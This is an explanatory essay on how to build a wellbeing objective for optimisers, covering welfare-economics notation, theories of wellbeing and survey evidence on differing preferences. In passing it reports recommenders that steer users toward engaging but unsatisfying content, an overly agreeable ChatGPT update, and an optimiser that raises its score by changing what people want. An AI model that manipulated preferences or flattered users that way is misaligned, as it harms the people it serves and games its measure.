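# How to specify an objective for human wellbeing when people need different experiences

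## The parts of a wellbeing objective

A wellbeing objective is a rule for scoring possible outcomes by people's wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go for them. This can differ from how useful or admirable their lives are to others. Governments, employers and technology companies rely on such rules, or on rough substitutes, when they use a formal procedure to decide things like which road to build, who works on Sunday, which film to put at the top of the screen, or how a chatbot should answer someone who is upset. People differ in what does them good; some thrive in a noisy office where others cannot think. A wellbeing objective has to allow for such differences and still produce a single ranking of outcomes, so that the procedure can pick the best one.

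### Optimisers and objective functions

An optimiser is any process that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective. The objective function is the rule that gives each possible outcome a numerical score. AI safety researchers sometimes use "optimiser" more narrowly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) restricts the term to systems that run the search internally, against an objective they explicitly represent. The wider sense is the useful one for wellbeing because it includes a finance ministry that ranks projects by a formula, even if civil servants do the searching with a spreadsheet.

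A small working example comes from the water utility in Suita, Japan, where one office has used an optimiser to draw up its staff rosters since May 2026. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) describes how it works. Some rules are constraints that every roster must satisfy, such as exactly six people on duty on a Sunday and at least one section chief at the main office. From the rosters that satisfy them, the program picks the one with the lowest total penalty, which is equivalent to maximising a score. Each day by which an employee's monthly total of weekend days off misses a target range adds 180,000 points to the penalty. Sending someone to the branch office again two days after their last turn adds 30, so one misplaced weekend day counts as much as 6,000 repeated branch duties. These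 weights have no natural unit. The developers and the employee responsible for the roster set them by trial, keeping the set whose results staff found acceptable. For 14 employees over 245 days, the program found a provably optimal roster in about three minutes.

"Optimal" here means only optimal by that list of penalties. The program also reads a file of the days off that employees have requested, but the current version doesn't use it in its constraints or objective, so two rosters that differ only in how many of those requests they grant get the same score. Employees' wishes can still affect the roster outside the optimisation, because booked leave is entered as a fixed event and staff review each draft.

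### Why "make people's lives go well" is not yet an objective

Almost everyone would endorse the instruction to make people's lives go well, but no optimiser could follow it, because it assigns no number to anything. It doesn't specify whose lives count, over what period, which facts about them matter, by what standard, or what to do when helping one person harms another. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by AI researchers in The Gradient, makes the same criticism of the slogan that AI should serve humanity. Before anyone can act on the slogan, someone has to make it precise enough to write into code or law. The essay surveys philosophy, psychology and economics and finds no consensus on what wellbeing is. It argues that progress is possible without one, because people have always pursued good lives without an agreed theory, and imperfect measures of things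 like relationships and meaning can still guide a product.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can in practice translate a developer's whole intent into a formal objective, so some mismatch is inevitable. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because how good an objective needs to be depends partly on what will be optimising it. A rough measure may be good enough for a journalling app but far too rough for a system that can rearrange a city.

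### From outcomes to a ranking

Welfare economics, which judges outcomes by how people fare in them, offers a way to divide the problem into parts. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start with outcomes. No decision-maker could handle a complete description of a possible world, so an outcome is a simplified model of one. It gives each person an attribute bundle, which is the set of facts about their situation that the objective takes into account, such as income, health, leisure or local air quality. Research on income tax often uses only consumption and leisure. In such a model, a policy that ruined people's health but left their consumption and leisure unchanged would count as harmless. Richer bundles are more accurate but harder to work with, and Adler and Decancq observe that the literature has no rigorous account of how much to include. Many economic models also simplify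 time. Wellbeing scores should in principle cover whole lives, but these models have a single period, so they ignore the fact that people die at different ages and change during their lives.

Each person also has a preference, written R, which ranks attribute bundles. Two people with the same pay and hours can disagree about whether a shorter week with less money would be better. The preference that matters for wellbeing may not be the one a person acts on. Adler and Decancq assume laundered preferences, which are preferences corrected for misinformation and inconsistency, and perhaps for malice. They leave open how far the correction should go, which is itself a moral question.

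The wellbeing measure w(a, R) turns a person's attribute bundle a and preference R into a number. Its definition includes any theory of what makes a life good and any method for ensuring that a 7 for one person means the same as a 7 for another. Because w takes R as an input, the same bundle can receive different numbers for different people without a separate rule for each of them. Someone who thinks preferences are irrelevant to wellbeing can still use the notation, with a measure that ignores R.

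After this step, an outcome is a list of wellbeing numbers, one per person. The social welfare function ranks these lists, for example by adding up the numbers or by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. Using only these numbers implies that two outcomes cannot differ in value unless somebody fares better or worse in one of them. Philosophers call this view welfarism, and it is controversial.

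The last part is the optimiser's power to change the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes this formally. The optimiser chooses a policy, and the environment determines how probable each outcome is under that policy. The optimiser picks the policy with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. The objective function doesn't determine which policies are available, yet the same flaw in it can be trivial or disastrous depending on what they are. For example, leaving health out of the attribute bundle matters little if the optimiser can barely affect anyone's health, but it matters a great deal if the optimiser can trade health away for something that does score. Under the conditions the paper studies, random or simple behaviour is safe, and catastrophe comes from pursuing a slightly wrong goal with great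 competence. If the measure depends on preferences, an optimiser that can influence what people want can raise w(a, R) either by improving a or by changing R until people favour what they already have.

### Ana and Ben

A toy case with two people shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the attribute bundle contains only the level of stimulation in a person's day from noise, company and novelty. Ana does best at level 2 and Ben at level 8. Each person's wellbeing is 10 minus the squared distance from their best level, so at level s Ana's is 10 − (s − 2)² and Ben's is 10 − (s − 8)². The numbers are comparable between them by assumption, and zero has no special meaning.

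| Arrangement | Ana's wellbeing | Ben's wellbeing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at level 2 | 10 | −26 | −16 |
| Both at level 4 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Both at level 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both at level 8 | −26 | 10 | −16 |
| Ana at 2, Ben at 8 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If they must share a level, 5 is the natural choice. It is the average of their best levels, and it gives the highest total score and the highest score for whoever is worse off. But it is neither person's best level, and each scores only 1 out of a possible 10. The loss depends on how far apart their best levels are. Here, each person is 3 steps from their best level and loses 9 points. If their best levels were 4 and 6, each would lose only 1 point by sharing level 5. So it is partly an empirical question whether one setting for everyone is a small compromise or a bad mistake.

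Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Separate levels give Ana and Ben 10 each and a shared 5 gives them 1 each, so separate levels are better. They are also better than every other shared level, since no shared level gives either person more than 10 and none gives 10 to both. Applying the principle only requires comparing each person's life in one outcome with that same person's life in another, without judging whether Ana gains more than Ben. This makes the principle hard to reject, but it also limits which outcomes it can rank. Among shared levels, it rules out anything below 2 or above 8, because both people would gain from moving back towards the middle. Between 2 and 8, any change that helps one of them hurts the other, so the principle can't rank those levels.

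Whether people can have separate volume levels depends on the physical setup, not on values. One loudspeaker in an open-plan room forces everyone to share a level, while two rooms or a pair of headphones allow different ones.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People arguing about wellbeing objectives often confuse three claims: that one state is best for everyone, that one rule determines what is best for each person, and that one ranking settles conflicts between people. Any of these can be true while the other two are false.

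Ana and Ben have no best state in common, but a single rule covers them both: take the distance from the person's own best level, square it, and subtract from 10. The reverse is possible too. Imagine that level 5 were best for both of them, for Ana because it gives her the most pleasure and pleasure is what makes her life go well, and for Ben because it is what he wants and getting what he wants is what makes his life go well. One state would then be best for everyone with no common rule behind it. (A list that names each person and states what is good for that person would technically be one rule, but an empty one. The claim is interesting only if the rule mentions no names.)

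People's interests can conflict even when everyone agrees on what is good for each person. Suppose a third person, Cleo, does best at level 2, like Ana, and all three must share the same level. Adding up wellbeing favours level 4, where Ana and Cleo have 6 each and Ben has −6, for a total of 6. At level 5 all three have 1, for a total of 3. Leximin, a rule that compares outcomes first by how the worst-off person fares, favours level 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) compares these and several other ways of ranking outcomes from the same wellbeing numbers. Conflicts can also arise when the same state is best for everyone, since two people who both need quiet can still compete for the only quiet room.

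A single ranking could also be right even if different things were good for different people at the most basic level. Numbers produced by different theories can still be added, as long as they are comparable.

Confusing these claims leads to two mistakes. One is to conclude that, because no state suits everyone, no objective for wellbeing is possible. The formula for Ana and Ben is a counterexample. The other is to assume that a good measure of each person's wellbeing determines what the optimiser should do, when the choice between levels 4 and 5 is still open.

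### Where institutions already need such objectives

The most explicit wellbeing objectives are in public policy. The UK government, in *The Green Book* (2026), requires departments to compare options for significant spending by their social value, which covers all the benefits, costs and risks that affect people's wellbeing. One unit they can use is the WELLBY, a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Analysts may also weight money by who receives it. They divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3, so a pound for a group on half the national median counts about two and a half times as much as a pound for a group on the median. The exponent estimates how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, so the weighting is part of measuring wellbeing and doesn't express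 special concern for the poor. The weighting is also the same for all groups with the same median income, even if their members differ in how much they benefit from money. The resulting score gives only an initial ranking. The government tells officials that a single metric is not enough to decide on, and that they should also weigh risks, distribution and effects that have no price.

Many employers use software for decisions like those in the Suita case. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. This definition is broad, and many of the tools record data without optimising anything, but it also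 includes tools that allocate work schedules. Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Some designs account for individual differences. In *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being*, Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues (2025) built a model for assigning error-checking tasks to financial analysts. It allows each analyst their own objective function, including which kinds of task that person finds satisfying.

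Recommendation systems already personalise, because they rank films, posts or products for each user. The difficulty is choosing what to personalise for. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Netflix, aims for the highest expected long-term "member utility", which it describes as a proxy for satisfaction and retention. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one wants. The training data consist of what members did, and long viewing sessions and strong explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, count as successes. But what people choose can differ from what makes them better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work by Anwar and Hardt showing that a recommender can exploit this difference by steering users towards options that are engaging but unsatisfying.

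The makers of AI assistants face the same gap across nearly every part of life. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) measures success by whether people leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks, although the company also tracks whether they return. Earlier that year it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it changed how it used feedback to look beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, asks the company's assistant, Claude, to give weight to users' long-term flourishing without imposing its own notion of what is good for different individuals. The document is prose guidance for training and contains no formula, but it includes recognisable parts of a wellbeing objective. For example, it allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would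 endorse on reflection, which is a form of laundered preference.

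## What makes a life go well, and how the answer varies between people

The formula for Ana and Ben scored levels of stimulation but didn't specify what makes a level good for anyone. Level 2 might be best for Ana because she enjoys quiet, because she wants it, or because it lets her do something worthwhile, like thinking. An optimiser doesn't need to distinguish between these reasons as long as they all favour the same level. When they favour different levels, the wellbeing measure needs a theory of what is good for a person in itself, rather than for its effects. Regular exercise may be good advice for almost everyone, but Heathwood (2010) points out in *Welfare* that a full justification of such advice has to end in something that is good apart from its effects. Philosophers call such things basic, intrinsic or non-instrumental goods. Theories of what they are mostly fall into three families.

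### Hedonism

Hedonism is the theory that pleasure is the only basic good for a person and pain the only basic bad. In the simplest version, which Jeremy Bentham made famous in the eighteenth century, the value of a pleasure increases with its intensity and duration. If h(t) is how pleasant someone's experience is at time t, with negative values for pain, then their wellbeing is the total of h(t) over their whole life.

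An optimiser following this theory would have to observe people's feelings moment by moment. Preferences would matter only as evidence of what people enjoy. People differ in what causes their feelings. Noise pleases Ben and hurts Ana, for example, so the same office gives them different values of h. The attribute bundle therefore has to include the facts about temperament that determine how each of them reacts, because otherwise the measure would give them both the same score in the same room.

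It is less clear what the optimiser should look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes an old doubt about whether eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo have any single feeling in common. Hedonists can reply that pleasures resemble one another as colours do. They can also define a pleasure as an experience the person wants to continue, but then hedonism is hard to distinguish from a preference theory.

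Adding up pleasure over time also implies that an oyster's life, with only faint pleasure, would be better than eighty years of a rich human life if it lasted long enough, which many people reject. If the human life is worth 10 units a year and the oyster's a thousandth of a unit, the two are equal after the oyster has lived 800,000 years. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are higher in quality, so no amount of basic animal pleasure can equal them. Critics object that if something like nobility makes a pleasure better, then pleasantness is not the only thing that matters, and the theory is no longer hedonism.

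### Preference theories

According to a preference theory, also called a desire theory, it is basically good for a person to get what they want and basically bad for them to want something and not get it. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that most versions give more weight to stronger desires. On the standard versions, a desire is fulfilled when what the person wants happens, even if they don't feel satisfied or never find out. The optimiser would therefore have to know what each person wants, how strongly they want it, and whether it happens. People want different things, which is why R appears in w(a, R). Economists came to favour this approach partly because choices seem to reveal preferences fairly directly, whereas pleasure and pain are inside people's heads.

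Theorists disagree about how to score a whole life. One method adds up the desires that come true and subtracts those that don't. Another goes by which whole life the person would most like to lead. Derek Parfit devised a case in which the two methods give different answers. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and a dose will always be there. The adding method counts this as a large benefit every day. Most people would turn down the offer, and the whole-life method also ranks their lives as better without the drug. However, some people have no preferences about their lives as a whole, or can't form any. The ranking R is closer to the whole-life method, because it records what someone prefers overall and contains no separate desires to count.

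Both methods need a rule about which desires matter. Parfit also imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping that he recovers, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger does recover, it is odd to conclude that Parfit's own life has gone better. Counting only desires about oneself avoids this conclusion, but it also excludes Red Sox fans' desire for their team to win the World Series, and a win is surely a good thing in their lives. Counting only what enters a person's awareness gives a plausible answer in both cases, but it also implies that a spouse's affair does no harm if it stays secret and changes nothing else. The choice of rule determines how much of the world an optimiser has to monitor for each person.

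Desires also change. Suppose someone has wanted for years to go skydiving on their fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. It seems better for them to stay on the ground, however long they held the earlier desire. But Heathwood notes that if they would spend years regretting that choice, perhaps they should jump.

### Objective lists

According to an objective-list theory, certain things are basically good for people whatever their attitudes to them. Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, takes a typical list to include at least pleasure, knowledge, autonomy and friendship. Some theorists explain what belongs on the list. Perfectionists, for example, think the items are good because they develop human nature. Others accept that the basic goods may have nothing else in common.

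Here the optimiser would have to find out whether people have friends and know things, not just whether they feel that they do. It would also have to decide how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. Heathwood's example is comparing what someone learns from a newspaper article with the freedom they gain each day from a higher speed limit, and he reports that some philosophers doubt there is any fact about how such goods compare. People achieve each good in different ways. For Ana, friendship may be long conversations with two people, while for Ben it may be dinner with a large group. People might also differ in how much each good adds to their wellbeing, though this is more contentious.

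The most serious objection to objective list theories is that an item on the list may not benefit the person who gets it. Heathwood imagines a carpenter who finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier with his trade and a softball game after work. It is hard to believe that going through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake would improve his life. Defenders often reply that a theory of what is good for people doesn't justify forcing it on them, and that autonomy can be on the list too. That answers the charge of paternalism, but it doesn't show that studying chemistry would benefit the carpenter at all.

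### Three hard cases

The theories rarely give different answers about ordinary life, because people tend to want and enjoy the things on the lists. Philosophers have invented cases where the answers differ. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, gives its users whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that they are on a machine. John Rawls described a talented man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. A more realistic case is the deprived person who could not get what they wanted and has learned to want little. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences.

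| Case | Hedonism | Preference theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life on the experience machine | As good as a real life that feels the same | Worse, for anyone who wants real friends and achievements | Worse, if the list includes friendship or knowledge |
| Counting blades of grass | Good, if he enjoys it | Good, if it is what he most wants | Poor, apart from any pleasure or autonomy in it |
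| Deprived and wanting little | Good, if the person is contented and free of pain | Good, if the person gets the little they want | Poor, if the person lacks goods such as knowledge and autonomy |

Nozick thought that plugging into the experience machine would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not merely feel as if they were. Some hedonists reply that the thought experiment misleads us because we imagine knowing about the machine, which would be upsetting, while the user doesn't know about it. Their critics ask why learning about the machine should upset anyone if only experience matters.

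A subtler reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the hedonist's best, accepts that the intuition against plugging in is strong but explains it away. People who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than people who lose themselves in activities they think worthwhile, so believing that achievement matters for its own sake is useful even if it is false. The reply shows that the experience machine does not quickly refute hedonism, but hedonists must still endorse plugging in wherever the machine works. The argument for filling the world with one ideal experience starts from the same commitment. Preference theories avoid it only to the extent that people want things other than experiences, since someone who wanted only experiences would lose nothing by plugging in.

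The grass-counter case leaves less room for argument. Some preference theorists accept that his life is good for him and add that we can still criticise it on other grounds, such as taste. This verdict is easier to accept if he finds the counting appealing than if he merely feels driven to do it. Heathwood suggests that a preference theory could count only what a person finds truly appealing, which would also exclude the joyless addict's desire for the drug in Parfit's example.

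Adaptive preferences matter most in practice. Suppose a girl longs to go to school, cannot, and after some years stops wanting to. On the simplest preference theory she is now better off, because her preferences have changed, although her circumstances have not improved. Hedonism gives a similar result if she becomes content, though it would still count any pain or hunger she has stopped complaining about. An objective list that includes knowledge still counts her missed schooling as a loss, which is the answer most people want.

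But adaptation is not always a misfortune. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has also adjusted her wants to what is possible, and it would be strange to discount her love of chess for that reason. The theory needs a way to distinguish her from the girl who gave up on school. One suggested test is whether each of them would keep her new preference if she knew more.

### Laundered preferences and full information

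Laundering means correcting preferences before counting them. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) shows how hard it is to stop correcting once you start. If a man wants a wrench only because he wrongly thinks it will do the job, getting it doesn't help him, so we have to exclude desires that rest on false beliefs. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic, so we also have to count the desires she would have without the error. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we have to correct for ignorance as well. Someone else has heard all about opera but would want it only after sitting through some, perhaps with training. Another person would love doing stand-up comedy if he were less shy.

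The preferences that count now belong to an ideal observer with complete information, wide experience and the right character. But Noggle remarks that he might want a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or might want to leave philosophy for an MBA if he became more worldly. Deciding which of these characters is right seems to require already knowing what makes a life go well.

Many preference theorists stop at a full-information account, on which what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew the facts and vividly understood what each option would be like. David Enoch has asked why a preference theorist should idealise even this far. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. But if things are good for people because they want them, there seems to be no independent fact that better-informed wants would reflect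 more accurately.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a person can be mistaken about what an option is really like. Cleansing her palate between ice creams gives a taster a better test of which flavour is her favourite, even though it is her favourite only because she likes it best. Similarly, a person who wants something under a false impression of it doesn't want it as it actually is.

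This is a good reason to correct false impressions, but not to remove malice. A cruel person may know exactly what cruelty involves and want it anyway. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect full information to remove such desires are implicitly assuming an objective list. Removing malice therefore needs a separate moral defence.

Another problem is that an informed self may want things that are no use to the actual person. In James Griffin's example, a man might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but serving it to him now, while his palate is untrained, would do him no good. Peter Railton tries to avoid this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In his version of the theory, something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. But the adviser might feel only contempt for someone so ignorant, and requiring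 the adviser to care about my wellbeing would be circular, because the adviser's wishes are supposed to define my wellbeing. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser also can't reasonably want me to acquire a desire that would be irrational for me to have, so its recommendations can't go beyond the information that it could reliably pass on to me.

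Heathwood defends an alternative that counts all of a person's actual desires over time, without laundering them. Suppose you long for a slice of cherry pie and don't know that you have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it satisfies one desire, which is good for you in itself, but it is bad for you overall because it frustrates many others, such as the desires not to be ill and to go on a hike. The theory gives the right answer about the pie, but it works less well for the girl who gave up on school, because she may have no frustrated desires left to count.

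A full-information account can help her if learning what school is like would revive her desire for it. Philosophers disagree about whether school would be good for her before she has that desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that on a desire theory, only a desire she actually has can make something good for her. A view on which school benefits her without any such desire is an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires as evidence. Sobel disagrees, arguing that if I would love pineapple once I tasted it, pineapple suits me now, even though I have never wanted any. On either view, laundering preferences makes preference theories less appealing in practice. Choices may reveal what people currently want, but nobody can observe a fully informed person choosing between lives.

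### Whether one person has one informed ranking

A full-information account assumes that each person's informed self would arrive at a single ranking of possible lives. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that the informed self has to know what every life would be like from the inside, and a description can't convey what some experiences are like.

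Suppose, then, that the informed self lives through the candidate lives one after another. The earlier lives will change how it experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has lived through many first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone would. Suppose instead that the informed self forgets each life before starting the next. This avoids the first problem, but the informed self may rank a monk's life and a trader's life differently depending on which it has just lived, and it isn't obvious which ranking should prevail. If this is right, the R in w(a, R) may not exist for large choices, even for one perfectly informed person.

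The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lays out this argument in steps and collects replies. Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes a mistake. No ethical theory can promise that in every possible case, and an adviser who may sometimes be wrong doesn't need perfect acquaintance with every life. The philosopher Mark Murphy similarly argues that a preference theory could require less than full information. Anton Tupa argues in a 2006 thesis that the adviser doesn't have to adopt the viewpoint of each life to assess it, because knowing facts about the life could be enough. One commenter on the post would accept that some pairs of lives have no ranking. A theory of wellbeing can leave some comparisons open, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head. Fifteen years after raising the objection, Sobel himself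 still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

Accepting gaps in the ranking seems the most honest of these replies, but an optimiser couldn't then use w to choose between two lives that fall in a gap. How much this matters depends on the decision. Ana can spend a week at level 2 and a week at level 8 and report back, and neither week will fundamentally change who she is. Becoming a parent or entering a monastery could. Sobel's argument is therefore a serious objection to an objective that ranks whole lives, but only a slight one to an objective that sets office noise.

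### Whether the same things are good for everyone

*Welfare Invariabilism* (Lin, 2018) defines invariabilism as the view that the same theory of wellbeing is true of everyone whose life can go well or badly. Variabilism is the denial of this view. A variabilist might think, for example, that children need a different theory from adults.

Different things make people happy, but this is no evidence against invariabilism, just as one formula could cover both Ana and Ben despite their different best levels. Quiet can be good for Ana and noise for Ben because each gets pleasure from it, because each gets what they want, or because they achieve the same listed goods in different ways. All three theories therefore predict that people will need different surroundings. A counterexample would need two people who still differ in what is good for them after accounting for differences in what gives them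 pleasure, what they want and their circumstances.

Fletcher argues against a different thesis, also called invariabilism: the claim that anything basically good in one context must be good in every other.

1. The leading theories all assume it. Hedonists count every episode of pleasure. Simple preference theorists count every desire that comes true. List theorists such as John Finnis regard knowledge as good for a person in all cases, whether the person likes it or not.
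2. Each theory has counterexamples. A terrorist enjoys the suffering he causes in a playground. A man takes pleasure in the respect of colleagues who secretly mock him. A prisoner who has led a miserable, solitary life learns shortly before his death, from a note in his cell, that gorillas cannot swim. He is indifferent to the fact, and it seems to do nothing for him.
3. These counterexamples have a common source. Most critics agree that some pleasure and some knowledge are good for people, and object only to counting all of it.
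4. Narrower goods don't solve the problem. A theorist could replace pleasure with pleasure that doesn't rest on a false belief, and knowledge with knowledge of important truths. But this merges the good itself with the background conditions that let it do someone good. The narrower goods also turn out to vary: the joy of wrongly thinking one has solved a philosophical problem can improve a life, and learning how the universe began may do nothing for someone who is destitute. There is also a risk that "important" just means "the kind that improves wellbeing".
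5. Giving up invariabilism doesn't mean giving up general principles. A theorist can first list the things that are able to improve a life and then work out when they do.

Opponents can resist the counterexamples. A hedonist may accept that the terrorist's pleasure is good for him but condemn him on moral grounds, and Finnis could accept that the prisoner benefits a tiny amount. Fletcher's distinction between a good and its background conditions makes no difference to an objective function, because "count pleasure, except where it rests on a false belief" gives every life the same score as "count pleasure that doesn't rest on a false belief". The claim that even narrower goods vary is a bigger problem, because it suggests that the list of exceptions could be long. As an illustration, Fletcher sketches a theory he calls implausible, in which pleasure is the only good, with three exceptions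 for pleasures that are malicious, base or based on falsehood.

That sketch also shows how much the two theses differ. Its exceptions apply to everybody, so it is variabilist in Fletcher's sense but invariabilist in Lin's.

Lin argues that the number and variety of beings with wellbeing don't support variabilism, and that we should accept invariabilism, the view that the same theory of wellbeing is true of all of them. *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* presents Lin's argument from infancy, which shows what goes wrong if the theory changes during a life. A newborn who is full of pleasure and almost free of pain has a life that is going well, so the theory true of him can't require abilities he lacks, such as holding beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose that for adults the only basic good is getting what one values, and that this theory becomes true of the child once he is able to value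 things. If he doesn't yet value anything, his wellbeing drops to zero at best, although he feels exactly as he did the day before. Gaining an ability can't plausibly do that to him, so the adult theory is false even of adults.

A programmer could still write both theories into one function, with one rule for infants and another for everyone else. Lin's argument applies to that function too, since the child's score would collapse when he moved from one rule to the other, though nothing in his experience would explain the drop. But a list that includes pleasure as well as more demanding goods avoids this collapse, because pleasure still counts after the child grows up. The argument rules out only theories on which every basic good requires sophisticated abilities. A defender of such a theory might question whether a child could be able to value things for any length of time without valuing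 any.

### The individual's own nature and values

Some philosophers tie a person's good more closely to that person's individual nature. Daniel Haybron, in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008), argues that wellbeing consists at least partly in fulfilling one's own emotional nature, meaning the ways of living in which a person is disposed to be happy. By happiness he means a broad emotional condition, which is more than a series of pleasures or a favourable opinion of one's life. He appeals to each individual's nature, whereas perfectionists in Aristotle's tradition appeal to human nature in general. On this view, an optimiser would have to learn what kind of life suits each person's temperament, which might differ from what that person wants. For example, a shy man may long for a political career that would make him anxious and miserable.

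Valerie Tiberius argues in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) that a life goes well to the extent that the person succeeds by their own values, provided that those values fit their emotions and desires and can be pursued together over time. That condition would also count against the shy man's political ambitions. Lin names Tiberius's theory among those the infancy argument is meant to refute. The argument less clearly applies to Haybron's theory, because a newborn already has something like an emotional temperament.

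Both theories apply a single rule to everyone, so they aren't variabilist, even though what they count as good differs between people. The same is true of an objective list with personal weights, which is probably the easiest of these ideas to turn into a formula. Suppose a year of chemistry would give the carpenter 4 units of knowledge but reduce his pleasure by 2 units. If both goods have a weight of 1, the year improves his life by 2. If knowledge has a weight of 0 for him because he doesn't care about it, the year makes his life worse by 2. If it has a weight of 0.25 because he has little aptitude for abstract work, his life is worse by 1.

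Whether such a list remains objective depends on where the weights come from. The test is whether a weight would change if the carpenter wanted or cared about different things while his circumstances, abilities and feelings stayed the same. A weight based on aptitude would not, so the theory is still objective, even though the weight is specific to him. If the weight is based on what he cares about, his attitudes help determine what is good for him, and the theory is a hybrid. It is still more restrictive than a preference theory, because grass-counting stays off the list however much someone cares about it. Many philosophers would welcome the change, since hybrid theories, on which friendship or knowledge benefits people only if they enjoy it or want it, do not imply that chemistry is good for a carpenter who neither enjoys nor wants it. But they also bring back the problem of the girl who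 gave up on school. If the weight on knowledge falls to zero when she stops wanting to learn, her missed education no longer counts as a loss. It would still count if knowledge had a minimum weight that did not depend on her attitudes, but then the carpenter would also be credited with some benefit from chemistry that he finds hollow.

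## Evidence on how much people differ in what does them good

All three families of theory predict that Ana and Ben will do best in different surroundings, but none predicts how different, so that has to be measured.

People can differ in what they want, and they can differ in how the same experience affects them. A teenager may want an evening on Instagram and feel worse after it, so evidence about wants can't stand in for evidence about effects. (People also differ in how they answer questionnaires, since one person's 7 may describe the same life as another's 8.)

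### What people want

The most detailed evidence on wants comes from surveys in which people choose between small improvements to their own lives. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) analysed 574,282 such choices by 896 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The respondents rated 126 aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, including their sleep, financial security and family's happiness. They then chose between changes to those ratings, such as 4 more points on one aspect or 5 more on another.

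The model uses the choices to estimate weights, where an aspect's weight is the value a person puts on one more point of it. Offered a gain in either of two aspects, a person should pick the one for which the weight times the number of points is larger. Someone who takes 2 points of family happiness over 6 points of sleep must therefore value a point of family happiness more than three times as much as a point of sleep. Because people answer inconsistently, the model adds random error. It estimates both the typical weight of each aspect and how much that weight varies between people.

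Family, health and money had the highest typical weights, and most aspects related to status were among the lowest. Parents valued one point of their children's health as much as 67 points of an average aspect. A point of life satisfaction, which the UK government's WELLBY is based on, was worth only about 2 points of an average aspect.

Individuals' weights also vary widely around the typical ones. Respondents agreed most on a group of aspects that included broad measures such as happiness and life satisfaction. Even for these measures, a person one standard deviation above the typical weight gave the aspect 1.8 to 2.6 times that weight, and a person one standard deviation below gave it the typical weight divided by the same factor. The two people's weights therefore differ by a factor of about 3 to 7. In slides on the same survey, Benjamin and colleagues report the widest disagreement over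 aspects involving spouses and children.

Some of this variation comes from people's circumstances rather than their tastes. A person in constant pain may put a high weight on health because they have so little of it. In the notation w(a, R), their attribute bundle a differs from a healthy person's, but their preference R may be the same.

Benjamin and colleagues try to distinguish differences in taste from differences in obstacles by looking at how the weight people put on an aspect of wellbeing changes with how much of it they already have. If people have the same tastes but face different obstacles, those with the least will want more of it the most, so the weight will fall as the level rises. If they face the same obstacles but have different tastes, those who care most will have worked hardest for it, so the weight will rise with the level. Many aspects showed the falling pattern, notably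 health and money, and a few showed the rising one. As a check, the economists asked respondents whether people who don't care about getting more of an aspect already have plenty of it or don't value it. The answers correlated moderately, at 0.41, with the patterns in the choices. Only differences in taste require a separate R, because one formula can handle differences in obstacles for everyone, as long as it gives extra points less value for people who already have many.

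Sex, income and education barely predicted either. Not feeling anxious was the only one of the 126 aspects on which men and women clearly differed. The few other group differences mostly reflected people's situations. For example, older respondents put more weight on physical health, and Black respondents put more weight on not facing discrimination.

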